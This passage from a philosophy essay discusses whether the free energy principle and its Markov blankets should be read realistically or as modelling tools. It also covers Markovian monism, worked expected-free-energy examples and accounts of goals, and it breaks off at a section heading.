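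Kirchhoff and colleagues' main example of a harmless distortion is Galilean idealisation, in which a scientist simplifies a problem to make it solvable and hopes to restore the missing detail later. Someone who studies a frictionless plane can still be trying to learn about real slopes. A model may also mix claims of different kinds. In models based on the free energy principle, they take the neurons and reflex arcs literally but treat variational free energy as an abstraction, like the infinitely large populations in some biological models. They apply this approach to four features of models based on the principle.

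| Feature | Instrumentalist complaint | Realist reply |
|---|---|---|
| Variational free energy | Organisms don't literally minimise it | Organisms that keep surprisal low resemble the model in that respect |
| Markov blanket | A formal partition isn't a physical boundary | It can represent a boundary indirectly |
| Bayesian inference | Brains don't calculate with Bayes' rule | Brains can approximate the result |
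| Ergodicity (time spent in a state matches its probability) | Living things change too much | They return to similar states, such as a body temperature near 36.5°C |

The reply about Bayesian inference is the most persuasive. Kirchhoff and colleagues take it from the philosopher Jakob Hohwy, who points out that approximate inference consists in reducing the divergence between a system's states and the states it would have if it inferred exactly, not in doing exact inference with rough numbers. A brain that reduces this divergence is literally performing approximate inference, even if nothing in it calculates with probabilities. This makes the realist's claim testable, because the divergence might fail to shrink after a disturbance. Kiefer and Hohwy also think that worries about mistaking Markov blankets for real things are misplaced. They argue that a theory represents the world by sharing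 its structure, just as an organism's internal model does.

Kirchhoff and colleagues think the question of truth arises once someone proposes a process theory, an account of how a particular kind of creature implements the principle, such as how a bacterium finds food. They don't apply their realism to the bare mathematics. Robertson, Kiverstein and Kirchhoff, in a short summary of the article, treat the success of models of eye movements as initial evidence for realism. In one study that the article describes, researchers tracked people's eyes and recorded magnetic signals from their brains while they searched a simple display of dots. The coupling between two attention networks changed during the search, which fits the idea that these connections encode beliefs about what one would see by looking elsewhere. This result probably also fits other theories in which connections adapt during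 a search, so it is weak evidence for the free energy principle in particular.

The diagnosis of a fallacy seems correct, but it only removes an argument against realism, and Kirchhoff and colleagues conclude only that realism is a "live and tenable option". The two sides also disagree less than the labels "realist" and "instrumentalist" suggest. Thomas van Es, one of the instrumentalists they criticise, calls the generative model a scientific construct that captures real statistical relations. Kirchhoff and colleagues agree, and add that capturing real relations is enough for realism. A harder problem is whether free energy is a Galilean idealisation. Physicists can make a frictionless model of a slope more realistic by adding friction, but it is unclear what could be added to variational free energy to make it a more realistic model of a cell.

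Kirchhoff takes the argument further in *The Idealized Mind*. An online introduction to the book says that the brain does not literally compute and neurons do not send messages, but that models that describe them this way are still consistent with realism. For instance, vision scientists use a mathematical filter called the Laplacian of a Gaussian, which blurs an image and then picks out abrupt changes in brightness. Kirchhoff argues that no population of neurons or physical computer can compute this function. Treating neurons as if they computed it is still useful, although it is misleading to conclude that they do.

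One commenter, Wolfgang Stegemann, objected that we know what friction is before we set it to zero, but we have no settled notion of neural representation to simplify. Kirchhoff agreed that the two cases differ, and replied that without the idealisation there is no representation in the neurons at all. This makes his realism rather limited. Egan defends a broader realism in *Some Physical Systems (Literally) Compute*, arguing that a computational model leaves out noise and much else but is still meant to describe a real property literally. That property is the causal organisation that enables an organism to detect edges.

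Another objection concerns truth. In *Challenging Kirchhoff on the Semantics of Models and Theories*, Drayson takes the book to claim that some scientific theories are neither true nor false. If Drayson is right, the book conflicts with the article on the literalist fallacy, which includes in a realist interpretation the claim that models can be true or false. A realist who gives up that claim needs another way to say what a successful model gets right.

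### Patterns

Wu and Jiang (2026) make a case for realism in *Reclaiming Realism for Active Inference Models*. They accept the diagnosis of the literalist fallacy but think it has limitations. They propose that we should take a model to describe something real if it captures a pattern that exists independently of anyone's mind and is weakly emergent. A weakly emergent pattern results entirely from what the parts do, though we may be able to find it only by watching or simulating them. For example, a traffic jam can travel backwards along a motorway while every car in it moves forwards, and someone who tracks the jam can predict where the next cars will brake without knowing anything about the drivers.

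The idea of a real pattern comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Ladyman explains in *Patterns All The Way Up* that Dennett meant it to justify attributing beliefs and desires within a scientific view of the world, and that others extended it to emergent things in general. Roughly, a pattern passes Dennett's test if it lets us describe the data more briefly than by listing them. Pattern realism can therefore accommodate idealisation, since a brief description has to leave things out. Instrumentalists often argue against realism on the grounds that one piece of behaviour may have several good explanations. Pattern realism can accommodate this too, because there may be more than one real pattern to describe, as with a traffic jam and the individual cars in it.

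Only some of the systems that the free energy principle describes pass Dennett's test. In the simplest case of the three-variable example, the internal state's flow is −μ + b/2, and adding that μ encodes a belief doesn't shorten this description or improve its predictions. But if we model a rat as having a belief about where the food is, we might predict hundreds of its movements from a few numbers. Pattern realism could then justify treating the rat's belief as real without justifying the same for everything that has a Markov blanket. It wouldn't give free energy any special status, though, since a model based on rewards might capture the same pattern equally well.

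### Markovian monism

In *Sentience and the Origins of Consciousness*, Friston, Wiese and Hobson (2020) use Markov blankets to address the relation between mind and matter. Their position, Markovian monism, consists of two claims. The first is that there is fundamentally only one type of thing and one type of irreducible property. The second is that if a system with a Markov blanket has mental properties, it has them partly because it has the blanket.

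The argument uses information geometry, which measures the distance between probability distributions by how easy they are to tell apart. Two bell curves with means of 0 and 1 overlap heavily if both have a standard deviation of 1, and the distance between them is 1. If both have a standard deviation of 0.1, they hardly overlap and the distance is 10.

Friston and colleagues find two such geometries in any system with a blanket. The intrinsic geometry concerns probabilities *of* internal states. If we know roughly where an internal state starts, our probability distribution over its later positions changes until it reaches the steady state, and we can measure how far the distribution travels. The extrinsic geometry concerns beliefs *about* external states. In the three-variable example, moving the internal state from 0 to 1 shifts the mean of the encoded belief by 1. The belief's variance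 is 0.5, so the distance between the two beliefs is about 1.4. Friston and colleagues associate the intrinsic geometry with physics and the extrinsic geometry with computation, and possibly with mind.

The two geometries are necessarily linked, because the expected internal state can't move without changing the belief it encodes. Whenever we can describe behaviour by mentioning these beliefs, we can also describe it without mentioning them. The extrinsic geometry therefore doesn't support dualism, the view that some mental properties are irreducible to physical ones. A dualist could still add irreducible properties, but they would not depend on the Markov blanket. Since Friston and colleagues assume that blankets are relevant to the mind, they reject dualism.

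Friston and colleagues also reject several kinds of monism. Panprotopsychists believe that the basic constituents of the world have special properties that can combine to produce consciousness. Neutral monists hold that the basic constituents may be neither mental nor physical, and dual-aspect theorists hold that reality has both a mental and a physical aspect. Friston and colleagues object that all three views would require everything with a blanket to actually represent its surroundings, and that neutral monism and dual-aspect theory would imply that single cells have minds. They prefer reductive materialism, on which physical properties explain mental ones and conscious systems differ from unconscious ones only in degree, as a heap of sand differs from a few grains.

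Friston and colleagues make the boldest metaphysical use of the principle, but they are cautious about attributing beliefs to simple things. They point out that we could credit a lectern with the belief that the best way to persist is to do nothing, and the lectern still wouldn't have the belief. They distinguish systems that only behave as if they computed from systems where a computational description helps to explain something, and they ask which of those also represent. But they don't provide an account of computation that would let us tell the two kinds of system apart.

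Most of the argument depends on the assumption that Markov blankets are relevant to the mind. If every distinct thing has a blanket, then everything with a mind has one, but so does everything without a mind, just as both have mass. To show that blankets help to explain the mind, Friston and colleagues would need to say what else a thing needs in order to have one.

Beni (2021), in *A critical analysis of Markovian monism*, objects that Markov blankets are parts of scientific models, and that we can't infer the ultimate nature of a system from the nature of the models that represent it. Beni considers models as material things, as fictions and as mathematical structures, and argues that none of these views supports either neutral monism or reductive physicalism. For instance, a mathematical structure may be neither mental nor physical, but it doesn't follow that a brain it represents is neither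 mental nor physical.

Ramstead and colleagues' distinction between the two models only partly answers Beni. If a brain's internal and external states really are conditionally independent given its blanket, that is a fact about the brain, and we may infer it from an accurate model. This lets us attribute the model's structure to the brain, but not infer what the brain is ultimately made of.

Friston and colleagues come close to conceding this. They suggest that structural realism may be the most tenable way to treat the two geometries. This is the view that successful theories get the relations between things right and may leave the nature of those things open. Structural realism fits the mathematics well, but it can't be a reason to prefer materialism. The link between the geometries shows that Bayesian beliefs, defined as conditional densities, are reducible to physical states, but a dualist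 would dispute that experiences and thoughts are Bayesian beliefs in that sense.

### Being a thing and appearing to infer

On a realist reading of self-organisation, a cell's staying distinct from its surroundings and its appearing to infer what they are doing are the same fact described in two ways. The principle defines a distinct thing as one with a Markov blanket. If the other conditions of the derivation hold, the cell's internal states already encode beliefs and its most likely behaviour already descends free energy, without anything further happening inside the cell. So inference doesn't cause the cell to stay distinct, just as a triangle's three sides don't cause its three angles.

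Inference therefore can't be what keeps the cell together. To explain what does, biologists still have to say how the cell repairs its membrane and where it gets its energy. The redescription also applies to both sides of the boundary, and Ramstead and colleagues even describe nature as inferring how best to dissipate the energy that any organised structure holds.

A realist reading requires the boundary between a system and its surroundings to exist independently of any observer. A convection cell in heated oil, for example, appears to infer only if a statistical boundary separates it from the rest of the oil. If that boundary depends on which variables an observer has chosen, so does the appearance of inference.

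## The case for reading the principle as a modelling tool

An instrumentalist about the free energy principle accepts the mathematics but treats the boundary, and the inference behind it, as parts of a scientist's model. A model in which a bacterium has beliefs about its pond may predict the bacterium's movements very well even if the bacterium has no beliefs. Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues supplied much of the argument for this view in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022), although they recommend the view only to people who insist on using Markov blankets to mark boundaries. Their article drew 35 commentaries, several from Friston's collaborators.

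### Pearl blankets and Friston blankets

Bruineberg and colleagues distinguish two things that people call a Markov blanket. A Pearl blanket is a feature of a statistical model, and it saves calculation by showing which variables a statistician can ignore. A Friston blanket is a physical boundary, such as the one between a cell and its surroundings. They compare Pearl blankets to contour lines, which exist only on the map, and Friston blankets to the rivers and mountains that the map depicts.

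Kiefer and Hohwy object that walkers do expect a steep climb where contour lines are close together. A contour line represents elevation, which is as real as a river. This is a good reply to the view that a Markov blanket couldn't represent something real. But surveyors know what contour lines represent and can check them with an altimeter. A Markov blanket represents a pattern of conditional independence, and someone still has to show that this pattern coincides with the edge of an organism.

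Bruineberg and colleagues say the shift from one kind of blanket to the other began with a simulation in Friston's *Life as we know it*. The simulated particles moved through a thick fluid and influenced their neighbours through mechanical and electrochemical forces. A third of them had no electrochemical influence on the others. Once the particles had formed a blob, Friston tabulated which ones influenced which and took the eight most densely connected as the internal states. He then identified their parents, children and co-parents to find the blanket. The blanket particles surrounded the internal ones, much as a membrane surrounds a cell.

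The resemblance is less impressive than it looks. The forces act only over short distances, so the particles that interact with a dense cluster will mostly be the ones next to it. Friston's choices also affected which particles formed the blanket. The table included electrochemical influences but left out mechanical ones. A different threshold for counting an influence, or a number other than eight, would have produced a different blanket.

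Later writers often slid from saying that a boundary can be modelled as a Markov blanket to saying that it is one. Allen and Friston (2018) wrote in *From Cognitivism to Autopoiesis* that one can describe a system's boundary as a Markov blanket, and on the next page that the system's existence depends on conserving its boundary, "known technically as a Markov blanket".

### The missing premises

Bruineberg and colleagues associate the two kinds of blanket with two research programmes. In *inference with a model*, someone uses a model to estimate things they can't observe. The user may be a scientist, an organism modelling its surroundings, or both at once. For example, Parr, Mirza and colleagues (2019) recorded people's eye movements and brain activity and used a statistical model to infer which model of the visual scene the people's brains were using. Markov blankets only simplify the calculations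 in such work.

In *inference within a model*, the model covers an organism and its surroundings, and a Markov blanket in the model marks the organism's boundary. Within the model, the organism makes inferences and the scientist observes them. This programme is much more ambitious, because it could tell us what counts as an organism or a mind. But a Markov blanket is defined for a set of variables and a probability distribution over them, and scientists have to choose which variables to use to describe a physical thing. Anyone who wants to infer a physical boundary from a blanket therefore needs a further premise about how the model relates to the world.

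A literalist assumes that the world really is a network of blankets within blankets. Bruineberg and colleagues accept that somebody could defend this assumption, but only as the starting point of a metaphysical theory, because it doesn't follow from the mathematics. Colombo (2022), in *Nothing but a useful tool?*, replies on the literalist's behalf that many mathematicians already believe in abstract structures, and that some theorists take the universe to be a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to simple rules. These precedents make literalism less eccentric, but they aren't arguments for it.

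A realist adds the more modest premise that the right model represents boundaries that are really there, which requires some way to identify the right model. The standard method, Bayesian model selection, favours models that predict the data well without being too complex. But the result depends on which data the scientist has collected. A brain scan that only records activity in small blocks of tissue can't support a model of individual neurons. Bruineberg and colleagues reply that if the realist has an independent reason to prefer one model, that reason locates the boundary and the Markov blanket adds little.

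Kiverstein and Kirchhoff (2022), in *Scientific realism about Friston blankets without literalism*, accuse Bruineberg and colleagues of the literalist fallacy. But a realist who allows for any amount of idealisation still has to say which idealised model to trust about the boundary. Kiverstein and Kirchhoff also argue that the choice of model isn't arbitrary, because the scientist's explanatory interests guide it, but an instrumentalist can agree with that.

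Another problem is circularity, which Facchin (2022) raises in *There is no "inference within a model"*. A blanket is always the blanket of some variable, so we have to pick out the internal variables before we can find it. This means we can't use blankets to discover which things are systems. Facchin thinks this defeats even instrumentalists who hope to use blankets as a rough guide to real boundaries.

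### Where a patient ends

Bruineberg and colleagues use the knee-jerk reflex to illustrate the problem. A doctor taps a tendon with a hammer, neurons in the patient's spinal cord fire, and the leg kicks. The patient can also kick on purpose by sending a motor command to the same neurons. Somebody else could also move the leg by kicking it.

Suppose the motor command is the internal state. Its blanket contains its cause (the patient's intention), its effect (the firing of the spinal neurons) and the other cause of that effect (the doctor's hammer). So the hammer is part of the patient's boundary, and by Friston's rules it counts as a sensory state.

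An example with invented numbers shows why the hammer has to be included. Suppose a motor command occurs in one trial in ten. Independently of the command, the doctor swings the hammer in one trial in eight and hits the tendon four times out of five, so the tendon stretches in one trial in ten. The neurons fire if there is a command, a stretch or both. If we know only that the neurons fired, the probability of a command is 0.53. If we also learn that the doctor swung the hammer, it falls to 0.12, because the hammer probably explains the firing.

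This model is arguably too coarse, since the hammer affects the neurons only by stretching the tendon, which sends a signal to the spinal cord. If we add the stretch signal to the model, the hammer is no longer part of the blanket. When the neurons fire after a stretch signal, the probability of a command is 0.10, and when they fire without one, it is 1. Knowing what the doctor did doesn't change either probability. Adding the signal has moved the boundary from the doctor's hand to the inside of the patient's leg, although the patient hasn't changed.

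| Internal state | Is the stretch signal in the model? | Blanket |
|---|---|---|
| Motor command | No | Intention, spinal firing, hammer |
| Motor command | Yes | Intention, spinal firing, stretch signal |
| Spinal firing | No | Motor command, hammer, leg movement, somebody else's kick |

Taking the spinal neurons as the internal state doesn't help, because somebody else's kick then becomes part of the patient's boundary. We could keep adding variables, but we have no clear place to stop. Anderson (2017) observed in *Of Bayes and Bullets* that there is always a cause closer to the brain, down to the chemicals at the nearest synapse. None of the blankets in the table coincides with the patient's skin.

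The path-based version of the principle has the same difficulty because it uses the same four-way division of states. The motor command directly influences the spinal neurons, so if the command is internal, their firing must be an active state. External states can't directly influence active ones, but in the coarse model the hammer directly influences the firing, so the hammer can't be external.

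Friston accepts in a commentary that no blanket is privileged, but denies that blankets are therefore arbitrary, since there are many ways to carve nature at its joints. Kiefer and Hohwy similarly argue that a scientist's interests determine which pattern of independence to study, but that the pattern is still real. They seem to be right. Once we have listed the variables, the hammer's carrying information about the command is a fact about patients and doctors, and we could be wrong about it. The example therefore doesn't show that blankets are fictions, but it does show that the patient has no single blanket, which we would need in order to use blankets to say where the patient ends.

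### Where a mind ends

Philosophers have used Markov blankets to argue about whether the mind is confined to the brain. Hohwy draws the boundary around the brain, while Andy Clark, who defends the view that minds can extend into the world, lets it shift as people act. Menary and Gillett (2022), in *Markov blankets do not demarcate the boundaries of the mind*, point out that a Pearl blanket is compatible with both positions, so we can't use it to choose between them.

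Hipólito and van Es (2022), in *Free-energy pragmatics*, think nobody should want the principle to settle where a system's boundaries lie. Their example is a baseball player catching a ball. To understand the catch, we might study the player, the ball and the field. To understand the player's game, we would have to include the other players and the score, and to understand the player's weekly leisure, much more. They conclude that the boundary of the relevant system depends on the research question, and that an account of boundaries beyond what our research requires would serve no purpose.

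This example is weaker than the knee-jerk one. Someone studying a catch and someone studying a week's leisure have different subjects, so it isn't surprising that they draw different boundaries. In the knee-jerk example, the internal state stays the same while its blanket moves.

There is a precedent for using equations to decide where a system's boundary lies. *Return of the math* (Colling, 2022) describes a model of people who rotate their wrists in opposite phase, faster and faster, until their wrists suddenly start moving in phase. The same equations describe two people who sit side by side and swing their legs. Because the equations treat the pair as a single system that can't be split up, one could conclude that the system's boundary encloses both people.

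But pendulum clocks that hang side by side on a wall can also fall into step, because the wall carries vibrations between them. This doesn't happen to clocks on opposite walls. The wall doesn't appear in the equations. Colling concludes that facts about the mechanism determine where the equations apply, and that people who use Markov blankets to locate minds need to give a similar account of where to place the blanket. If they can, we will learn where the mind ends from the mechanism.

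### The Markov blanket trick

In *The Markov Blanket Trick*, Raja, Valluri and colleagues (2021) use the choice of partition to challenge the principle's generality. The trick is to impose the partition on a system after the fact and then redescribe whatever the system does as inference. The derivation makes this easy because it defines what the internal states "believe" once the partition is in place. Any system that tends to return to its usual states then counts as inferring.

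In *Predictions in the Eye of the Beholder*, Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020) showed that a steam engine and its Watt governor can be described as performing active inference. The governor keeps the engine at a steady speed with two weights on a spindle. As the engine speeds up, the weights swing outwards and reduce the supply of steam, and as it slows down, they drop and let in more. Engineers understand this well without mentioning beliefs, and Baltieri and colleagues asked what anyone gains by describing it as active inference. Other researchers have described the Earth's climate and enzyme reactions in the same way.

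These examples also show that realists can't pick out living or thinking things by counting only the blankets around systems that minimise free energy, because steam engines would count too.

Defenders can reply that generality is not a fault in a principle, since the principle of least action covers both thrown balls and planets. They can also deny that the free energy principle covers everything, because its conditions are strict. Bruineberg and colleagues themselves endorse a worry from Aguilera and Buckley that the conditions are so specific that the boundaries of living things are unlikely to meet them. Critics can consistently complain that the principle applies to everything and that it applies to almost nothing, because the complaints are about different practices. Modellers can find Markov blankets almost anywhere if they choose variables and thresholds freely, but they may find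 very few if they insist on the conditions in the derivation.

### Ramstead's defence

Ramstead (2021), in *The empire strikes back*, argues that Pearl blankets and Friston blankets are the same kind of blanket. Both are Markov blankets, the first in static statistical inference and the second in systems that change at random over time. Ramstead compares them to the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, which are the same numbers whether we treat them as natural numbers, with nothing between 1 and 2, or as real numbers, with infinitely many numbers between them.

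Bruineberg and colleagues answer that a Friston blanket requires a particular pattern of influence between the inside and the outside, as well as conditional independence. The comparison also seems to help them. A proof that relies on there being no number between 1 and 2 works for the integers but fails for the real numbers, even though 1 and 2 are the same objects in both. Likewise, statisticians' success with Markov blankets in their networks is no reason to trust a blanket as the boundary of an organism.

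Ramstead also argues that the free energy principle belongs to physics and doesn't commit anyone to realism. On the instrumentalist view Ramstead describes, all scientific models are literally false but useful. A model of an organism as inferring the causes of its sensations is a scientific model like any other, so there is no deep difference between inference with a model and inference within one. Scientists may use Markov blankets to model an organism's boundary, and can improve the model by checking how well it accounts for the evidence.

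This position is consistent, but it concedes most of what the critics wanted. If the boundary is a useful fiction, we can't cite it to settle where an organism or a mind really ends. Friston also seems to want more. He writes in the commentary that the principle uses blankets "in an ontologically robust sense" to model the actual boundaries of living systems, though one may be a realist or an instrumentalist about how the model does so.

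### Whether the tool is useful

*Living Models or Life Modelled?* (van Es, 2021) and *The Math is Not the Territory* (Andrews, 2021) had already argued that the principle's models are better read as instruments. Andrews holds that the framework is a mathematical structure that supports no philosophical conclusions until someone interprets it.

In the commentary *Making reification concrete*, Andrews (2022) compares modelling to a game in which children pretend that sand is lava. The game is harmless as long as the children remember that it is sand. Models based on the principle can suggest new ways to think about the causes of behaviour, much as game theory does in the social sciences, but they yield knowledge only when scientists connect them to measurements. Andrews therefore thinks that Bruineberg and colleagues have mistaken modelling strategies for claims about nature. Andrews's view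 is sensible as advice on using these models, but it is too generous as an account of what the principle's defenders mean, given what Friston and others have written about actual boundaries.

Bruineberg and colleagues describe instrumentalism as less problematic than realism but also less interesting. Colombo disagrees on both counts. A serious instrumentalist goes beyond the banal claim that mathematics is a useful tool in science and tries to explain why scientists are right to rely on a successful model without believing everything in it. This presupposes that the model is successful, for example in fitting the data, making new predictions or showing people how to intervene, so instrumentalism can't defend a model that has no evident use. Colombo doubts that active inference models have clearly done any of these things, and cites the Watt governor as a reason for doubt.

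Bruineberg and colleagues reply that researchers can judge active inference on its results, for instance as an alternative to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. They add that such models don't need Friston blankets. This is a fair defence of active inference, but it gives little support to the general principle. A robot that moves well under active inference is evidence that the method suits robots, but it gives us no reason to describe cells or candle flames as inferring anything. An instrumentalist about the general principle would have to show that describing such things as inferring is useful in itself. Bruineberg and colleagues raise the possibility that science doesn't need the principle.

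### What remains of goals and functions

An instrumentalist can still use the language of purpose. A modeller might assign a high probability to sugary surroundings, so that a simulated bacterium acts to reach them. The simulated bacterium then has a goal. Instrumentalists claim only that the model's success doesn't show whether real bacteria have goals, even if it predicts their paths perfectly.

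We can model the Watt governor as preferring a certain engine speed, and we know that this preference comes from engineers who wanted a steady engine. But if an identical device had come together by accident, the same model would fit it equally well, with the same goal. We therefore can't learn from the model where the purpose came from, or whether there was one.

Functions can also depend on the partition. In the coarse model of the knee-jerk reflex, the hammer is a sensory state of the patient. If the function of a sensory state is to inform the system it belongs to, then the doctor's hammer has the function of informing the patient's motor command, and it loses this function when we add the stretch signal to the model. This is an implausible account of what the hammer is for. An intrinsic function, which a part has because of the system it belongs to, can't depend on a modeller's choice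 of variables.

None of this counts against goals that an organism has because it uses its own model. Bruineberg and colleagues object to inference within a model, where the scientist draws the boundary and supplies the preferences. An animal that chooses between actions by predicting their effects might have a goal that no scientist supplied.

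## Goals as a system's model of the results of its own actions

The main account of goals built on the free energy principle concerns systems that choose between actions by predicting their results. On this account, a system has a goal if its generative model covers the results of its possible actions, and if it tends to take the action whose predicted results are closest to those it prefers. Active inference expresses this mathematically using a quantity called expected free energy.

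### Expected free energy

Variational free energy measures how badly a belief fits a signal that has already arrived. An animal deciding what to do next doesn't have the signal yet, so it has to judge each course of action, or policy, by the signals it predicts. The expected free energy of a policy is

G = risk + ambiguity

Risk is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the predicted signals from the preferred ones. Ambiguity measures how unreliable the signals will be. It is the entropy the signals would have if the animal knew the state of the world, averaged over the states the policy might lead to.

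Suppose an animal's stomach signals either "fed" or "hungry". The animal's preferences take the form of a probability distribution, with 0.9 for "fed" and 0.1 for "hungry". Under policy A it predicts "fed" with probability 0.8, and under policy B with probability 0.5. The signals are perfectly reliable, so there is no ambiguity and expected free energy equals risk:

G(A) = 0.8 ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.04

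G(B) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.51

A has the lower score, so the animal chooses A. If we swap the preferences, giving 0.1 to "fed" and 0.9 to "hungry", A scores 1.36 and B still scores 0.51, so the animal chooses B. The goal lies in the preference distribution, because that is all that changed; the animal's knowledge of where each policy leads is the same as before.

Saying that the animal "chooses" a policy simplifies slightly, because the scores become probabilities in the version that Kiefer (2025) describes in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*. With the original preferences and nothing else to favour either policy, the animal would pick A about 61% of the time. Modellers can add a parameter that makes the choice more or less decisive.

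Expected free energy also equals cost minus information gain. Cost is the average surprisal of the predicted signals, measured against the preferences. Information gain is how much the animal expects the signals to reveal about the state of the world. The table uses the original preferences and adds two more policies to show how the two formulas work.

| Policy | Chance of "fed" | Risk | Ambiguity | Cost | Information gain | G |
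|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0 | 1.20 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| C (certain food) | 1 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 |
| D (as B, but the stomach signals at random) | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 1.20 | 0 | 1.20 |

B and D lead to the same mixture of signals, but D is worse because the animal learns nothing from its signals. An animal that minimises expected free energy will therefore seek information, and if it has no preferences, it will do only that. *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex*, a 2026 paper that simulates neural activity with active inference, makes the same division between "pragmatic value" and "epistemic value".

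Policy C guarantees food, yet it scores worse than A, which leaves the animal hungry one time in five. This is because the animal is trying to match a distribution in which "fed" has probability 0.9, and C's probability of 1 overshoots that. If we raise the preference for "fed" to 0.99, C scores much better than A. A preference distribution therefore isn't quite a ranking of outcomes from better to worse, and a modeller who wants an animal to get as much food as possible has to choose the probabilities carefully.

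### Where the preferences come from

The formula does not determine the preferred distribution. In most simulations the modeller specifies it, and Kiefer points out that it then works much like the reward function in reinforcement learning. A sceptic could say that the theory assumes the goal and explains only how to pursue it.

Kiefer replies that a separately specified list of preferences is "not a deep feature" of active inference. In another version, the preferences come from the same generative model that makes the predictions. Averaging the model's predictions over all the actions the animal might take gives a distribution over the signals typical for that animal, and this distribution serves as its preferences.

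Friston and colleagues take a similar view in the paper on paths, and this is how expected free energy enters the general theory. They consider a thing whose own states undergo negligible random fluctuations, and rewrite the surprisal of its courses of action as expected free energy. Its most likely course of action is therefore the one with the lowest expected free energy. The probabilities of its sensory paths serve as its preferences.

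This result is elegant but circular, in the same way as the claim that the bead descends its surprisal. We calculate a thing's preferences from what usually happens to it, and then find that it tends to get what it prefers. For example, an animal that goes hungry nine days out of ten would count as preferring hunger.

A defender can appeal to evolutionary history. Tschantz, Seth and Buckley (2020), in *Learning action-oriented models through active inference*, allow that an organism may learn its preferences or acquire them over evolutionary time. *I like therefore I can, and I can therefore I like*, a 2024 paper on active inference and the regulation of the body, treats a bacterium's basic preferences about its energy level and chemical composition as preset by evolution and encoded in its genome. A starving bacterium can then go on preferring sugar, because its preferences reflect what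 kept its ancestors alive.

This seems to be the right kind of answer, but the explanation now comes from natural selection. The principle provides a notation for the bacterium's preferences, but the bacterium has these preferences and no others because of its ancestry. In *The Problem of Meaning*, Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022) look instead to how a living system produces and maintains itself, which is the subject of the next section.

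An agent can also appear to have a goal without having any preferred outcomes. Kiefer discusses simulated agents that are rewarded only for variety in their actions and in the states they reach. These agents explore aggressively, but they also appear to pursue goals. Death ends variety, so an agent that seeks variety over the long run has a reason to stay alive, and Kiefer argues that a "survival instinct" is implicit in the set-up. Someone who watched such an agent avoid danger might credit it with a preference for safety that the modellers never specified.

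### Looking ahead

If everything has preferences, having them does not distinguish one system from another. Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018), in *The Markov blankets of life*, accept that anything with a Markov blanket performs active inference, even a pair of coupled pendulum clocks. They call this "mere" active inference. In "adaptive" active inference, a system selects among actions by comparing the free energy it expects under each. It can do this only if its generative model has temporal depth, meaning that the model covers more than one possible future.

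One example is an animal that can't swim, standing on a riverbank. It can't find out what happens in the water without going in, so it has to rely on a prediction. If it has no beliefs about water, the river is attractive because going in would resolve the uncertainty, so the animal goes in and drowns. After a few generations of natural selection, its relatives keep a safe distance because they have a prior belief that creatures like them are not found in water.

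Kirchhoff and colleagues conclude that an organism in a changing environment must be able to infer the consequences of its own actions. The example doesn't quite support this. Selection could instead have produced a simple reflex to back away from wet ground, which would have kept the relatives just as dry. Planning has a clearer advantage when the danger is new or the safest route depends on several things, because no reflex will have evolved for those cases.

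Some defenders of the principle have gone further and proposed temporal depth as the test for having goals in the full sense. They apply it to five meanings of "teleology" that Mayr listed. The right-hand column shows the results, though Mayr would not have agreed with all of them.

| Mayr's sense | Example | Does anything compare predicted results? |
|---|---|---|
| A process that ends where physical laws take it | Tea cools to room temperature | No |
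| A process that a program directs | A bird migrates | Only if the program does so |
| A feature that natural selection has adapted | A wing suits flight | No |
| Deliberate purpose | Lionesses split into two groups, one to attack and one to cut off the escape | Yes |
| Cosmic purpose | Nature as a whole tends towards perfection | Nothing suggests so |

Cooling tea reliably reaches a certain end, but how fast it cools depends only on how much hotter than the room it is at that moment, not on where it will end up. Tea that is 40 degrees too hot loses heat about twice as fast as tea that is 20 degrees too hot. By contrast, a person about to drink the tea predicts that it will scald her, considers adding cold milk, and perhaps takes a tiny sip to find out how hot it is. The scald is an outcome she wants to avoid, and the sip offers an information gain.

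More surprisingly, evolution also has no goals on this view, just like the tea, although it has directions and results. Defenders of the principle describe natural selection as reducing free energy, since it produces organisms that fit their surroundings. But selection acts on existing variants according to how well they do now. It tends to remove a gene that is a slight handicap today, even if that gene would be a great help in the next ice age.

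Mayr, by contrast, held that an insect that selects its host plant acts purposefully because it carries out a program. If the program is a fixed response to a smell, the insect compares nothing and fails the test of temporal depth. Adapted features such as wings also fail, because they have no model of anything. The test concerns goals, so this isn't a fault, but it can't be used to explain what makes flying the function of a wing.

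Defenders of the test explain it in a way that conflicts with the steady-state derivation. They say that the tea is "Markovian", meaning that its next state depends only on its present state, and that planners are not. Kirchhoff and colleagues similarly describe a simple chain of states as "enslaved" by its here-and-now. But the derivation starts with a system whose flow depends only on its present state, and a planner is supposed to be such a system. If the planner's present state includes its beliefs and memories, it is as Markovian as the tea. The planner differs from the tea because some of its present states carry information about what would happen if it took actions it may never take. This is a valid distinction, but one has to interpret the planner's states to find it.

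### Strange particles

Friston and colleagues approach the same idea through the pattern of influence between states. In a "strange particle" ("particle" is their word for a thing), the active states do not directly influence the internal states, though the usual four-way division allows them to. Information about the thing's actions can then reach its internal states only through the sensory effects of those actions. A person's brain, for example, has to infer where the hand is from sight and from receptors in the muscles and joints.

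The hidden causes that the thing's internal states appear to infer therefore include its own actions as well as external states. Its beliefs cover what it is doing and what it will do. If the random fluctuations in its own states are also negligible, it appears to believe that it will follow the course of action with the lowest expected free energy.

On this account, when someone reaches for a cup, the brain infers that the hand will move towards the cup and predicts how the movement will feel. The hand isn't moving yet, so the prediction is wrong, and the muscles remove the error by moving the hand. Friston and colleagues call this planning as inference. They contrast it with a simpler kind of control in which a thing's most likely actions also have low expected free energy, but the thing has no beliefs about those actions.

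On this account, a strange particle infers its actions without necessarily knowing that it performs them, and a fish may be in this position. Even a thermostat can be called sentient in a weak sense.

The thermostat suggests that a system can't plan merely because its active states have no direct influence on its internal states. The heater affects the switch only by warming the room, which warms the metal coil that works the switch. If we count the heater as an active state and the switch as an internal one, the system has this pattern of influence, yet it doesn't compare possible futures. A claim that a system plans therefore needs evidence that its internal states have enough structure to encode the results of different policies.

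### A bacterium that learns what its actions do

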